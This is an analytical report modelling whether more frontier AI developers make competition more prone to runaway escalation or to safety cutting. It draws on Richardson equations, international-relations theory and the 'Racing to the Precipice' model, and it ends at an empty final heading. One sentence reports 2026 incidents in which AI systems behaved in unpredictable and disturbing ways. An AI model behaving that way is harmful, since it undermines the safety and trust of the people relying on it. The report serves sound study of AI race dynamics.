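# Whether More Competing AI Developers Make Races More or Less Prone to Runaway

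## The question, the actors and what runaway means

A small number of companies, nearly all in the United States or China, build the most capable AI systems. Each considers the others when planning its spending and releases. Analysts disagree about whether adding another company or country to the race makes it more or less dangerous. In this report, a developer is any company, laboratory or state project that trains AI systems at or near the frontier, which is the capability of the best systems at a given time.

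One view is that every capable new developer gives the others a reason to hurry. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that came close to matching the best system of the American company Anthropic at a fraction of the cost, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026). Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote the same month that Chinese advances had "intensified pressure on US rivals". David Sacks, formerly President Trump's chief adviser on AI, reasons similarly in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, where he is quoted as saying that the United States is only six to nine months ahead, so "every month counts".

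Someone who expects a crowded field to calm the race would interpret Kimi K3 differently. They would argue that two rivals respond to each other's every move, but that among nine developers no single move decides much, responding to all of them would exhaust a developer's budget, and finishing first is worth less if several others finish soon after. Writers who draw lessons for AI from nuclear history disagree on a related question, how dangerous rivalry is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 such works. In one, Stafford and colleagues modeled competition and found it particularly dangerous when competitors were closely matched. In another, Baum and colleagues suggested that credible threats of retaliation could let rival AI powers coexist fairly peacefully.

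### Runaway escalation and safety erosion

People who argue about the number of developers often have different disasters in mind. Runaway escalation is a race in which each side's effort drives the others to do more, without settling at a stable level. Safety erosion is the lowering of precautions by developers who fear that a rival will overtake them. It can happen without runaway escalation, as when two companies hold their budgets flat for years but cut a little more testing from every release. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) mentions a third process, in which AI systems speed up AI research, as one way progress could accelerate dramatically by 2030. This process is distinct because a single developer with no rivals could start it.

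Erosion can be stable in the sense of a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no participant gains by changing its own choice alone. For example, two developers might each choose between full safety testing and a short version. If both test fully, each gets an outcome worth 3. If only one cuts its testing, it gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both cut, each gets 2. Each developer does better by cutting whatever its rival does (4 against 3, or 2 against 1), so both cut and get 2, although both would get 3 if they tested fully. Neither gains by going back to full testing alone. Nothing in the example grows, including spending.

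### The Richardson model

For escalation the classic tool comes from Lewis Fry Richardson, an English physicist who tried to put the causes of war into equations. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, give his system for two countries with arms x and y:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term dx/dt is the rate at which x changes. The reaction coefficient k measures how strongly one side raises its effort in response to each unit of its rival's effort, and l does the same for the other side. The restraint coefficients a and b measure how strongly each side's own costs and limits reduce its effort. The constants g and h represent standing grievance or, in a commercial race, ambition, which pushes each side to raise its effort even when its rival makes no effort.

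With two identical sides and a = 1, effort stops changing when kx − x + g = 0, which gives x = g/(1 − k). At k = 0.3, both sides settle at g/0.7, about 1.4 times g, and return to that level if disturbed. At k = 0.9, they also settle, but at ten times g, so a stable race can still require ruinously high effort. At k = 1.2, they have no resting level. If the two sides are even, dx/dt equals 0.2x + g, so each side's effort grows faster as it gets larger, and once x is large it doubles about every 3.5 units of time. Ambition, g, affects the level at which a stable race settles but not whether a race settles.

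When the two sides differ, the condition for stability is ab > kl. If a and b are both 1, and one developer reacts strongly (k = 1.2) while the other reacts weakly (l = 0.3), then kl is 0.36 and the race settles. Runaway between two developers therefore depends on both of them, and one developer's strong reaction is not enough to cause it if the other barely responds. With more rivals, each developer reacts to several efforts at once, and the condition changes.

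Slow responses can also destabilise a race. Faria and Martynyuk add a delay to the equations, so that both reaction and restraint act on old information, and calculate how long the delay can be before the balance fails. Hill's earlier analysis had set the limit three times too high. For the identical pair with k = 0.3, their formula gives a limit of about 1.2 units of time. With a longer delay, the two sides overshoot, correct too late and swing more and more widely around the level where they would otherwise have settled. If a unit is a year, the limit is a little over fourteen months, and in that time a developer has to learn what a rival is doing, raise the money and build the data centre.

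When k exceeds a, effort grows until something outside the equations stops it, such as limits on money, chips or electricity, or a decision to slow down. El Financiero reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI all supported some kind of slowdown in 2026, after a run of incidents in which AI systems behaved in unpredictable and disturbing ways, though neither the US nor the Chinese government seemed inclined to follow. Such pacing (deliberately slowing frontier development so that safety work can keep up) would amount to a larger a.

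### What the race is a race in

In Richardson's model, x was arms. For AI, x could be spending, which fits best because costs restrain it directly. It could also be computing power, of which the United States has roughly 16 times as much as China according to 80,000 Hours, or the pace of releases. Anthropic, xAI, Moonshot, Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek all released models between 16 and 24 April 2026, according to a table from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Anthropic and OpenAI had also both released models on 5 February. These clusters are weak evidence of a high k, because frequent releases sometimes coincide by chance and a company can shift a release date far more easily than a training run. The choice of x matters because the pace of releases could spiral while spending stayed level.

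Hatz finds that scholars tend to reject the phrase "arms race" for AI competition, chiefly because AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, whereas an arms race concerns a specific class of weapon. They prefer "technology race", and they accept that such a race may contain an arms race in military AI. The objection does not rule out the Richardson model, which requires only that rivals' efforts respond to one another, but it does matter for the coefficients. Unlike a missile, which is only a threat, a rival's AI model is also something to buy or learn from. According to El Financiero, the American start-up Polsia cut its monthly AI bill from a million dollars to 100,000 by moving most of its work to a model from the Shanghai company MiniMax. Where a rival's progress brings benefits as well as danger, k may be lower than it was for battleships. Customers also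 pay for AI, and that revenue loosens the restraint that costs impose, so a may be lower too.

### Three meanings of "more developers"

Imagine five developers that each spend 20 units a year, 100 in all.

A sixth developer may arrive with 20 units of its own, raising total effort to 120. DeepSeek's entry was close to this case. According to 80,000 Hours, all the most advanced AI companies were American in December 2024, and a month later this little-known Chinese firm released a model that rivalled their best.

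Alternatively, the total stays fixed at 100 units and ten teams get 10 each. A new lab in China might now divide the supply in roughly this way, because chips are scarce there. Zhipu (Z.ai), which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases because it lacks advanced processors, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

Alternatively, there could still be five developers and 100 units, but with the stragglers two months behind the leader instead of a year. Chinese laboratories mostly publish their models openly. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, says this openness helps them iterate faster. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese companies to cyclists who save energy by riding in the leader's slipstream.

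Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these cases. People who expect a newcomer to dilute the race tend to picture the fixed 100 units, while those who expect it to intensify the race picture 120. Both groups can be right about the case they have in mind.

### Who is near the frontier

Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 scores 150. The table below shows each developer's best model as of June 2026. Its last column converts points into months at 14 points a year, the rate at which Epoch AI calculates the frontier has advanced since September 2024.

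| Developer | Country | Best model, June 2026 | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic | US | Claude Fable 5 | 161.0 | 0.3 | under 1 |
| Google | US | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 155.1 | 6.2 | 5 |
| Meta | US | Muse Spark | 154.6 | 6.7 | 6 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen3.7-Max | 153.2 | 8.1 | 7 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 8.6 | 7 |
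| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | 151.4 | 9.9 | 8 |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 149.7 | 11.6 | 10 |
| xAI | US | Grok 4.3 Beta | 148.9 | 12.4 | 11 |

The number of frontier developers was therefore two with a cut-off of one month, four with six months, seven with nine months and nine with twelve months. All nine are companies, five American and four Chinese. 80,000 Hours would add Tencent and ByteDance to the Chinese group. Bengio and colleagues note that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025, but this is a looser test, since a company can write a framework without being near the frontier.

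Estimates of how many months open models trail closed ones are rough. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, trailed closed ones by 8 points on average from January 2026. It put that gap at four months, although the trend rate would give seven. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

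The ranking has also changed since June. In late November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis with 65 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was the best Chinese model with 47. Tom's Hardware places OpenAI, Google and Meta between the two and forecasts that the Chinese lag will reach as much as nine months, because of tighter export controls and new defences against distillation (training a model on a rival model's outputs). In December, 80,000 Hours and ChinaTalk still estimated the lag at six to seven months. That is close to the seven-month average that Epoch AI had measured since 2023, within a range of four to fourteen months.

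*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-owned newspaper China Daily, gives a gap of about 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the others. Alibaba's score in the table is only 5 percent below OpenAI's, but the frontier took about half a year to cover that difference, so months are a better unit than percentages for measuring a race.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the lag of open-weight models as three months in October 2025, four in May 2026, and six to seven in October 2026. The last figure covers only cyber capabilities, so it does not establish that the overall gap has widened.

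Models now hold first place only briefly. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it in February 2024. Seventeen models led between then and June 2026, for a median of about seven weeks each, and the longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* counts 17 changes of leader, but some were between models from the same company. OpenAI's GPT-5 replaced its own o3-pro in August 2025, and its GPT-5 Pro passed GPT-5 by half a point that October. Epoch AI also counts any increase as a change of leader, even one within the margin of error. Rival companies do overtake each other, but less often than every seven weeks.

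Qian concludes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that perceived threat drives the race more than measured capability does. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. But Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. Benchmarks had shown China months behind all year, yet talk of China catching up continued. If Qian is right, the y in Richardson's first equation is the rival's effort as developers and governments imagine it, and a newcomer can add to the pressure well before it nears the frontier.

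## How rivals add up in each developer's sense of threat

The course of a race among more than two developers depends on how each one combines its rivals' actions into a sense of threat. A developer might add up everything its rivals are doing, divide a limited amount of attention among them, or watch only the strongest. A newcomer can start a runaway race if developers add up their rivals' actions, but the same newcomer may make no difference if they watch only the strongest.

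### Adding up every rival

Suppose n identical developers each react to the total effort of all the others. For any one of them, with effort x, the two-party equation becomes:

dx/dt = k × (total effort of the other n − 1 developers) − ax + g

If all of them make the same effort, that total is (n − 1)x. Effort stops changing when (n − 1)kx − ax + g = 0, so each developer settles at:

x = g/(a − (n − 1)k)

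The race has this resting level, and returns to it when disturbed, only if (n − 1)k is less than a. With k = 0.3 and a = 1, two developers settle at 1.43 times g each, three at 2.5 times g and four at 10 times g. With five developers, efforts never settle, and once large they double about every 3.5 units of time. With nine, the doubling time falls to about half a unit. In every case, each developer reacts to each rival as mildly as it did when there were only two developers.

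Even when a race doesn't run away, having more developers can make the effects of a shock last longer. Suppose something raises everyone's effort at once, such as a false report of a breakthrough. Two developers lose half of the increase in about one unit of time, while four take about seven. If a unit is a year, four companies would still have half of the increase in their budgets about seven years after the report.

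Gaps between developers, by contrast, shrink at the rate a + k, which is 1.3 here, however many developers there are, because a developer that has fallen behind faces more total rival effort than the leader does. Identical developers in a runaway race therefore stay roughly level as they all increase their effort, so a race can be close and still be out of control.

Newcomers are seldom identical to the developers already there. Suppose a fifth developer joins the four that have settled at 10 times g, and the four react to it as they do to each other. If it sets its own budget at g and ignores the others, the four rise and settle at 13 times g. If it reacts to each of them with a coefficient above about 0.083, little more than a quarter of theirs, the race runs away. An entrant that reacts much less strongly than the existing developers can therefore destabilize a crowded race that is close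 to its limit.

### Dividing attention, or watching the strongest

Adding up rivals assumes that the attention a developer gives one rival doesn't reduce its attention to the others. If each developer instead divides a fixed amount of attention, K, equally among its rivals, then k = K/(n − 1), which amounts to reacting to the average rival. Its reactions to all n − 1 rivals then add up to K, however many developers there are. Each developer settles at g/(a − K), which is 1.43 times g when K = 0.3. When K = 1.2, the race runs away. Both results are the same for two developers as for twenty.

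The number of developers also doesn't matter if each one reacts only to its strongest rival, because it then responds to only one rival's effort. When the developers differ, the two leaders respond to each other as in the two-party model, and everyone else responds to the leader without influencing it. A newcomer changes the level of the race only if it becomes one of the top two.

Each new developer is another chance of that happening, though. If developers' ambitions are spread evenly between zero and 2g, the most ambitious of two developers will on average have an ambition of 1.33g, the most ambitious of four 1.6g, and the most ambitious of nine 1.8g. The number of developers therefore still has a mild influence on the race, which shrinks as more developers join.

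The formula k = K/(n − 1)^p covers these cases and the ones between them, where p measures how fast attention to each rival falls as the number of rivals grows. At p = 0 it doesn't fall, and developers add up their rivals. At p = 1 attention to each rival is inversely proportional to the number of rivals, so that number cancels out. Adding developers calms the race only if p is above 1. The table shows where each developer settles, in multiples of g, if K = 0.3 and a = 1.

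| Developers | Attention does not thin (p = 0) | Thins slowly (p = 0.5) | Thins in proportion (p = 1), or developers watch only the strongest | Thins fast (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.74 | 1.43 | 1.18 |
| 4 | 10 | 2.08 | 1.43 | 1.11 |
| 5 | runaway | 2.5 | 1.43 | 1.08 |
| 9 | runaway | 6.6 | 1.43 | 1.04 |

If each developer's attention to each rival falls slowly as rivals are added, the race stays stable with more developers but still runs away at thirteen. If it falls fast, adding developers can stabilize a race that would run away with only two. With K = 1.2 and p = 2, a race between two developers runs away, while three settle at 2.5 times g and five at 1.43 times g. Anyone who claims that more developers make runaway less likely needs a reason to expect p to be above 1.

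### Deutsch and Singer's argument for a crowd

The best-known attempt to supply such a reason comes from the study of war. In *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, Deutsch and Singer (1964) tried to explain why wars should become rarer and less intense as a system moves from bipolarity (two dominant powers) towards multipolarity (several), as diplomatic historians commonly believed.

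Their explanation is partly about the number of possible relationships. Among n powers there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two powers have one relationship, four have six and nine have 36. With only two powers, every dispute is between the same two sides, and each comes to regard the other as the enemy. With several powers, an opponent on one issue may be an ally on another. These cross-cutting ties give each power a reason to keep any one quarrel from escalating. AI companies have many such ties. Google, for instance, competes with Anthropic but also owns part of it and supplies it with chips.

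The rest of the explanation is that the more powers there are, the less attention each can give any one rival. With two powers, each can give the other all the attention it has for foreign affairs. With five, each has on average a quarter of that attention for each rival, and with nine, an eighth. Deutsch and Singer supposed that a country must give a rival some minimum share of its attention before it will behave in ways that lead to armed conflict. If the minimum were 20 percent, six powers could each give every rival just enough. A seventh would lower the average share to about 17 percent, so countries that divided their attention evenly would not give any rival enough to lead to armed conflict.

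This argument depends mostly on the minimum share. Dividing attention equally gives k = K/(n − 1), which only cancels the effect of having more rivals. With a minimum share, k drops to zero once there are enough developers, which is an extreme case of attention per rival falling faster than in proportion to the number of rivals. Deutsch and Singer also concluded that divided attention makes Richardson's escalating arms races less likely, but in Richardson's equations this follows only if something like the minimum share applies to budgets as well as to wars. It may not, because going to war takes the sustained attention of a whole government, whereas a company can decide to spend more on chips in a single board meeting.

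A developer also need not divide its attention evenly among its rivals. One with eight rivals could give 60 percent of its attention to a single company and under 6 percent to each of the other seven. If that company does the same in return, the two are effectively in a two-way race, and the other seven do almost nothing to calm it.

Richardson defined stability as a return to equilibrium, but Deutsch and Singer called a system stable if no single nation became dominant, most nations survived and no large-scale war broke out. A race among AI developers could easily meet Deutsch and Singer's definition but not Richardson's. For example, five companies might keep doubling their spending without any of them becoming dominant or going out of business.

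They also attached caveats that people who borrow the argument tend to leave out. They thought that even a multipolar system destroys itself in the long run if its members play by balance-of-power rules. Their example was Italy, where the number of city states fell from 70 or 80 to 10 between 1300 and 1527. They still judged tight bipolar systems to be much less stable, over both short and long periods. But they set aside any radical change in the quantity or effectiveness of weapons, a major omission when the argument is applied to AI, where the technology changes faster than anything else.

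Their practical conclusion also depended on arms control. They suggested that if the spread of nuclear weapons could be slowed or controlled, the shift to a more multipolar world in the 1960s might buy time to find a more dependable basis for peace. They hoped for more independent powers without more nuclear arsenals. In AI the two increase together, because each new frontier developer is both another independent actor and another owner of the technology people worry about.

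### Waltz's reply

Kenneth Waltz, a political scientist who became the leading defender of bipolarity, agreed that a world of many powers divides everyone's attention, but he drew the opposite conclusion. As Wayman explains in *Bipolarity and War*, Waltz thought that two powers that watch only each other learn to read each other well, while divided attention leads to miscalculation, which makes war more likely.

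Waltz had two further reasons for thinking a world with two superpowers was more stable. Each superpower could retaliate after a nuclear attack, so neither dared to launch one. Each was also strong enough to restrain its own allies, as the United States did when Britain and France seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Unlike his point about miscalculation, these reasons don't transfer easily to AI companies. OpenAI has no obvious equivalent of a retaliatory strike, and no junior partners at the frontier that it can restrain.

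Suppose every developer in Richardson's equations overestimates each rival's effort by an amount b. If developers add up their rivals, with k = 0.3 and a = 1, this mistake raises each developer's effort by 0.43b when there are two developers and by 9b when there are four. With four, each developer makes the error three times, once for each rival, and they all then respond to one another's increases. If developers instead divide their attention equally (K = 0.3), the increase is 0.43b however many there are, provided that b stays the same. Waltz claims that b grows with the number of rivals, because a developer that divides its attention among eight rivals will know each of them less well. More rivals would then raise effort, even though dividing attention keeps their number from strengthening the reaction itself.

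A developer can also underestimate a rival, in which case it stays calm for a while and then gets a shock, so its effort moves in jumps. How much developers misjudge each other depends on how visible AI progress is. Anyone can test a released model, and comparing nine public models is not much harder than comparing two. It is far harder to find out what companies are training and how many chips they have ordered, and there the number of rivals to track may matter a good deal. If Qian is right about perceived threat, b can be large even with a single rival.

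Haas (1970), in *International Subsystems*, reports that Richard Rosecrance expected multipolarity to bring less obsession with any one set of states and fewer arms races, but also more conflicts, with less predictable outcomes. Rosecrance therefore recommended combining features of bipolar and multipolar systems. Haas added that almost nobody had tested these hypotheses.

### What history shows about two powers and many

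In a 1984 study, Wayman argued that "bipolar" had been used for two separate conditions. Power may be concentrated in two states, or alliances may divide the states into two hostile blocs, and a system can have either without the other. In the Second World War, the alliances formed two camps, but power was spread among several countries that depended on one another. By the early 1970s, two superpowers dominated Europe, but the blocs around them had loosened.

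To test the effects of each, Wayman took measurements of the four to eight major powers roughly every five years from 1815 to 1965. For concentration, he used the top two powers' share of the major powers' total capabilities. For alliances, he counted each bloc and each unattached power as one pole, then divided the number of poles by the number of major powers. The two measures were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.01. He then compared both with the wars of the following five years.

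Wars tended to be smaller when power was concentrated. Wayman classed a period as bipolar in power when the top two powers held more than half of all capabilities. Three-quarters of the wars that began in such periods were small, while three-quarters of those that began when power was more dispersed were large, including both world wars. Wars were slightly less frequent when power was dispersed, but the difference was too small to be meaningful. On this evidence, Waltz was right about the size of wars. Wayman illustrates the reason with 1914, when Germany could not do without Austria-Hungary, its one European ally, so it gave Austria-Hungary a free hand against Serbia and was pulled into a general war.

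Alliances worked in the opposite direction, at least in the twentieth century. As the major powers moved from two blocs towards several independent positions, the amount of war in the following years fell, with a correlation of −0.56. Wayman's explanation is close to Deutsch and Singer's. Powers in the middle can host talks, mediate and set a more moderate tone, and cross-cutting ties make enemies less permanent. He warns that a state under threat on one issue may also exploit those ties by stirring up a quarrel on another to split the coalition against it.

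The finding about blocs does not hold for the nineteenth century, when looser alliances tended to come before more war. Wayman suggests that rising hostility caused both the looser alliances and the wars, as states left their alliances to keep their options open while war approached. He could not test this because he had no separate measure of hostility. War also reshapes alliances, so the correlations do not establish which caused which, and he calls his results preliminary. They still give a reason to distrust any simple count of poles. With nine frontier developers in only two countries, AI may have many poles in one of Wayman's senses and two in the other.

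Deciding what to count is also a problem. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita found that in the twentieth century more war followed when there were more possible relationships among poles, the reverse of Wayman's result. He had counted clusters among all states. Wayman points out that one cluster in 1960 consisted of Finland and Mongolia, and that it raised the number of possible relationships from 45 to 55, so it counted as much as NATO. A count of AI developers could mislead in the same way if it gives a company eleven months behind the frontier the same weight as the leader.

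### Three powers in a model

No modern period offers a test of three great powers. According to *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd*, an article on tripolarity and war, this is why scholars have paid the subject so little attention. In place of a historical test, there is a mathematical comparison by the physicist Alvin Saperstein.

Saperstein (1994) used chaos as a stand-in for crisis instability and a possible outbreak of war. Chaotic behaviour follows fixed rules but is so sensitive to its starting point that no one can predict it. In his models of competing states, the competition stays predictable under a narrower range of conditions as the system becomes more complex, and three states are less stable than two.

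A textbook equation shows how this can happen. Let each state's arms be a fraction of the most it could afford, and let next year's fraction equal r × y(1 − y), where y is the rival's fraction this year and r is the strength of the reaction. The state responds strongly to a moderately armed rival but eases off when the rival is near its maximum. With two identical states, arms levels settle if r is below 3. Above that they swing back and forth, and as r rises further they become erratic. If there are three states and each adds up its reactions to the other two, arms levels settle only if r is below 1.5. If each state halves its reaction to each rival because it now has two to watch, the threshold returns to 3.

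In Saperstein's model, a third party is also dangerous because each state adds up the threats from its rivals. His result supports the view that more rivals make a race more dangerous if states do this, but it isn't evidence that they do. He also measures danger differently from Richardson. Saperstein looks for chaos, which makes spending unpredictable, while Richardson's runaway is spending that grows without limit. Chaotic spending can stay within fixed bounds forever, and spending that doubles every year is a runaway but is predictable.

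### How military budgets respond

Military spending offers the most direct evidence on how countries combine threats. In *The Effects of the International Security Environment on National Military Expenditures*, Nordhaus, Oneal and Russett (2012) studied 165 countries between 1950 and 2000. They modeled how likely each pair of countries was to get into a deadly military dispute, then combined each country's estimates into a single probability that measured the threat it faced. When that probability rose by one percentage point, the country's military spending rose by about 3 percent.

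Small, independent risks combine almost by simple addition. If each rival carries a 2 percent chance of a deadly dispute in a given year, a country with one rival has a 2 percent chance of at least one dispute, a country with four has a 7.8 percent chance, and a country with eight has a 14.9 percent chance. Going from one rival to four would then raise military spending by about 17 percent. When the risks are large, each additional rival adds noticeably less than the one before. At 30 percent per rival, the second raises the total from 30 percent to 51, but a fifth raises it only 7 points from 76. A country that already expects a dispute therefore has less reason to react to another rival.

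The finding supports the idea that countries add up the threats from their rivals, at least when those threats are faint. But Nordhaus and colleagues' measure of threat already combines rivals, so their result doesn't show whether the most dangerous rival alone would have predicted spending just as well. Economists who compared different lists of relevant rivals found that a country's military burden mainly follows those of its neighbours by land or sea and of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. So even if countries add up threats, they seem to count only a short list of rivals.

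Kadera and several colleagues, in a review of work that followed Richardson's, describe a 1981 study by Majeski and Jones that looked for action and reaction in arms races between pairs of countries and found none. Three years later, Ward argued that earlier researchers had confused yearly budgets with stockpiles, and he found a reaction between the United States and the Soviet Union. In his analysis, each side responded to how far it believed it was behind in weapons already built. For AI, the equivalent would be to compare the chips developers have installed with those they believe their rivals have, instead of comparing annual spending.

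The reaction coefficient k may not be constant. Brandt and colleagues, whose work Kadera also covers, followed three hostile pairs (Israel and Palestinian groups, China and Taiwan, and India and Pakistan) and found that each pair moved between calm and volatile phases. The two sides were more likely to answer each other in kind during the calm phases, so a value of k averaged over both phases would fit neither.

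### Which rule AI developers follow

Nobody has estimated these coefficients for AI developers. The available evidence is a handful of episodes in which a company openly reacted to competition, nearly always from a specific rival.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The New York Times reported that within weeks Google's management had declared a "code red" and moved staff from research and other departments to work on new AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories, Google Brain and DeepMind. It had had a comparable chatbot, LaMDA, since 2021 but had not released it to the general public. Google therefore already knew the technology, but ChatGPT changed its view of what a rival could do with it.

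DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, on the day shares in the chipmaker Nvidia fell 17 percent, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, praised R1 and wrote that "we will pull up some releases". OpenAI released a new reasoning model, o3-mini, on 31 January. According to the technology news site The Information, Meta set up several teams of engineers to study how DeepSeek had built R1.

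OpenAI declared its own code red in December 2025, after Google released Gemini 3 in November. The Wall Street Journal reported that Altman told staff to concentrate on improving ChatGPT and postpone other projects, including advertising and shopping agents.

All of this suggests that developers respond more to their strongest rival, or at least the most alarming one, than to the combined progress of all their rivals. An example from January 2025 offers some support. On the day DeepSeek released R1, Moonshot released Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that it said matched OpenAI's o1. American companies said much less about Kimi than about R1. If they had been adding up Chinese progress, two strong models in one day should have alarmed them more than one, and Moonshot should have received some of the attention. However, DeepSeek had published its model for anyone to download and Moonshot had not,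 so the difference may have had more to do with openness than with how companies rank their rivals.

The code red of 2025 also partly fits the idea of divided attention. OpenAI staffed its response by taking people off other work, as a company with a fixed supply of effort would have to. But it took them mostly from projects unrelated to Google's challenge, so the effort that went into the rivalry increased. The company's total supply of effort may also grow over a year, even if it is fixed for a month. Deutsch and Singer could assume that a government has only so much attention for foreign affairs, but an AI company can hire more people and raise more money, and a frightening rival may help it do both. In that case K grows with the number of rivals, and dividing it among them no longer cancels their effect.

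These episodes can't show which of the three rules developers follow, because all three predict them. A developer will react to a rival's leap whether it adds up its rivals, divides its attention among them, or watches only the strongest. Telling the rules apart would require comparing reactions to the same leap in fields with different numbers of rivals. Google in 2022 had fewer rivals to worry about than OpenAI had in 2025, and it reorganised itself more thoroughly. But ChatGPT also threatened the search business that paid for nearly everything else at Google, which would explain the stronger reaction just as well.

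The episodes are also a biased sample. A code red produces a memo that someone leaks. A general feeling that the field is getting crowded may raise every budget by a tenth and leave no record, although this is the effect to expect if the threats from several rivals add up. Releases that drew no reaction also rarely make the news. A list of famous reactions will therefore make developers seem more excitable and more focused on single rivals than they are.

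It is also hard to say how much of each reaction would have happened anyway. On 17 January, three days before R1 came out, Altman had said that o3-mini was a couple of weeks away, and it arrived on schedule. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend about $80 billion on AI data centres that financial year, and it stood by the figure after DeepSeek's release. The visible reactions were mostly changes in timing and in who worked on what. Effects on spending, where a runaway race would cost the most, are much harder to find in the record.

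A developer may well weigh its rivals differently for different decisions. It can bring a launch forward within days of one rival's announcement. A data centre takes years to build, so a company planning one has to allow for every developer that might be at the frontier when it opens, which is closer to adding rivals together. A tenth developer would then have little effect on when the others release models unless it came near the top, but it could still lead all of them to build on a larger scale.

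## Cutting safety to finish first as teams are added

A developer that feels threatened can spend more, but it can also skip precautions to finish sooner. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) provides the standard model of that choice. It concludes that adding teams usually raises the risk of disaster but lowers it under some conditions.

### How the model works

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a capability, c, at random between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, then chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and full safety scores −0.1. It loses to a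 team with capability 0.5 and safety 0.3, which scores 0.2 and whose AI then has a 70 percent chance of causing a disaster.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the team's enmity and runs from 0 to 1. At e = 0, the team doesn't care who wins. At e = 0.5, a rival's success is worth half as much as its own, and at e = 1, a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

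The number µ measures how much capability matters compared with corner-cutting. Full safety always lowers a team's score by one point. If µ is 1, a team that drops every precaution gains as much as it would by moving from the bottom of the capability range to the top. If µ is 6, the gain equals only a sixth of that range.

### When no team knows how capable anyone is

Suppose no team knows any capability, including its own, and all of them choose the same safety level s. One team then considers cutting its safety by a tiny amount, ε. This raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e to it, so the expected gain is εse/µ. The cost is an extra chance ε of disaster, but the team causes that disaster only if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The expected cost is therefore ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain and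 the cost are equal:

s = µ/(en)

Disaster risk = 1 − µ/(en) if µ is less than en, and zero otherwise

Adding teams increases the danger because each team expects to face the consequences of its shortcuts less often, while its gain from taking them stays the same. The expected frequency drops from half the time with two teams to one time in ten with ten.

With enmity e = 0.5 and µ = 1, two teams can just sustain full safety, so the risk is zero. The risk rises to 33 percent with three teams and 60 percent with five. Enmity and the number of teams enter the formula only as a product, so five teams with an enmity of 0.2 are as safe as two with an enmity of 0.5.

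Armstrong and colleagues thought the assumption that a team does not know its own capability was close to the truth in 2013, when organisations knew what people and money they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

### When teams know their own capability, or everyone's

If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams take risks and strong ones don't. Let T = e(n − 1) + 1. A team with capability c chooses safety c/T, and any team at or above T takes full precautions. At e = 0.5, T is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five. A team with capability 1 therefore chooses a safety level of 0.67 against one rival and 0.33 against four. Averaging over all possible winners gives:

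Disaster risk = 1 − nµ/((n + 1)T) if µ is less than T, and (T/µ)^n/(n + 1) otherwise

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team wins, and its safety depends on Δ, its capability lead over the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to just under s − Δ. Winning would then be worth about s − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between teams. The runner-up has no reason to try if es is no larger than Δ, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ is at least e. With a lead of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

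The average gap between the top two teams is µ/(n + 1). At µ = 1 it is 0.33 with two teams, 0.17 with five and 0.1 with nine, so a bigger field usually leaves the leader with a closer pursuer and less room for safety. The formula is:

Disaster risk = 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) if µ is less than e, with (µ − e)^(n + 1)/(e(n + 1)µ^n) added otherwise

The table gives the risk of disaster at e = 0.5.

| What each team knows | µ | 2 teams | 5 teams | 9 teams |
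|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 | 0% | 60% | 78% |
| Its own capability | 1 | 56% | 72% | 82% |
| Everyone's capability | 1 | 42% | 67% | 80% |
| Nobody's capability | 6 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Its own capability | 6 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Everyone's capability | 6 | 8% | 19% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues were most surprised to find that, in their model, knowing about capabilities is never safer than knowing nothing about them. They therefore call this information a hazard. Whether it is worse for teams to know only their own capability or everyone's depends on µ and e, as the two-team column shows.

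### Why a larger field can be safer

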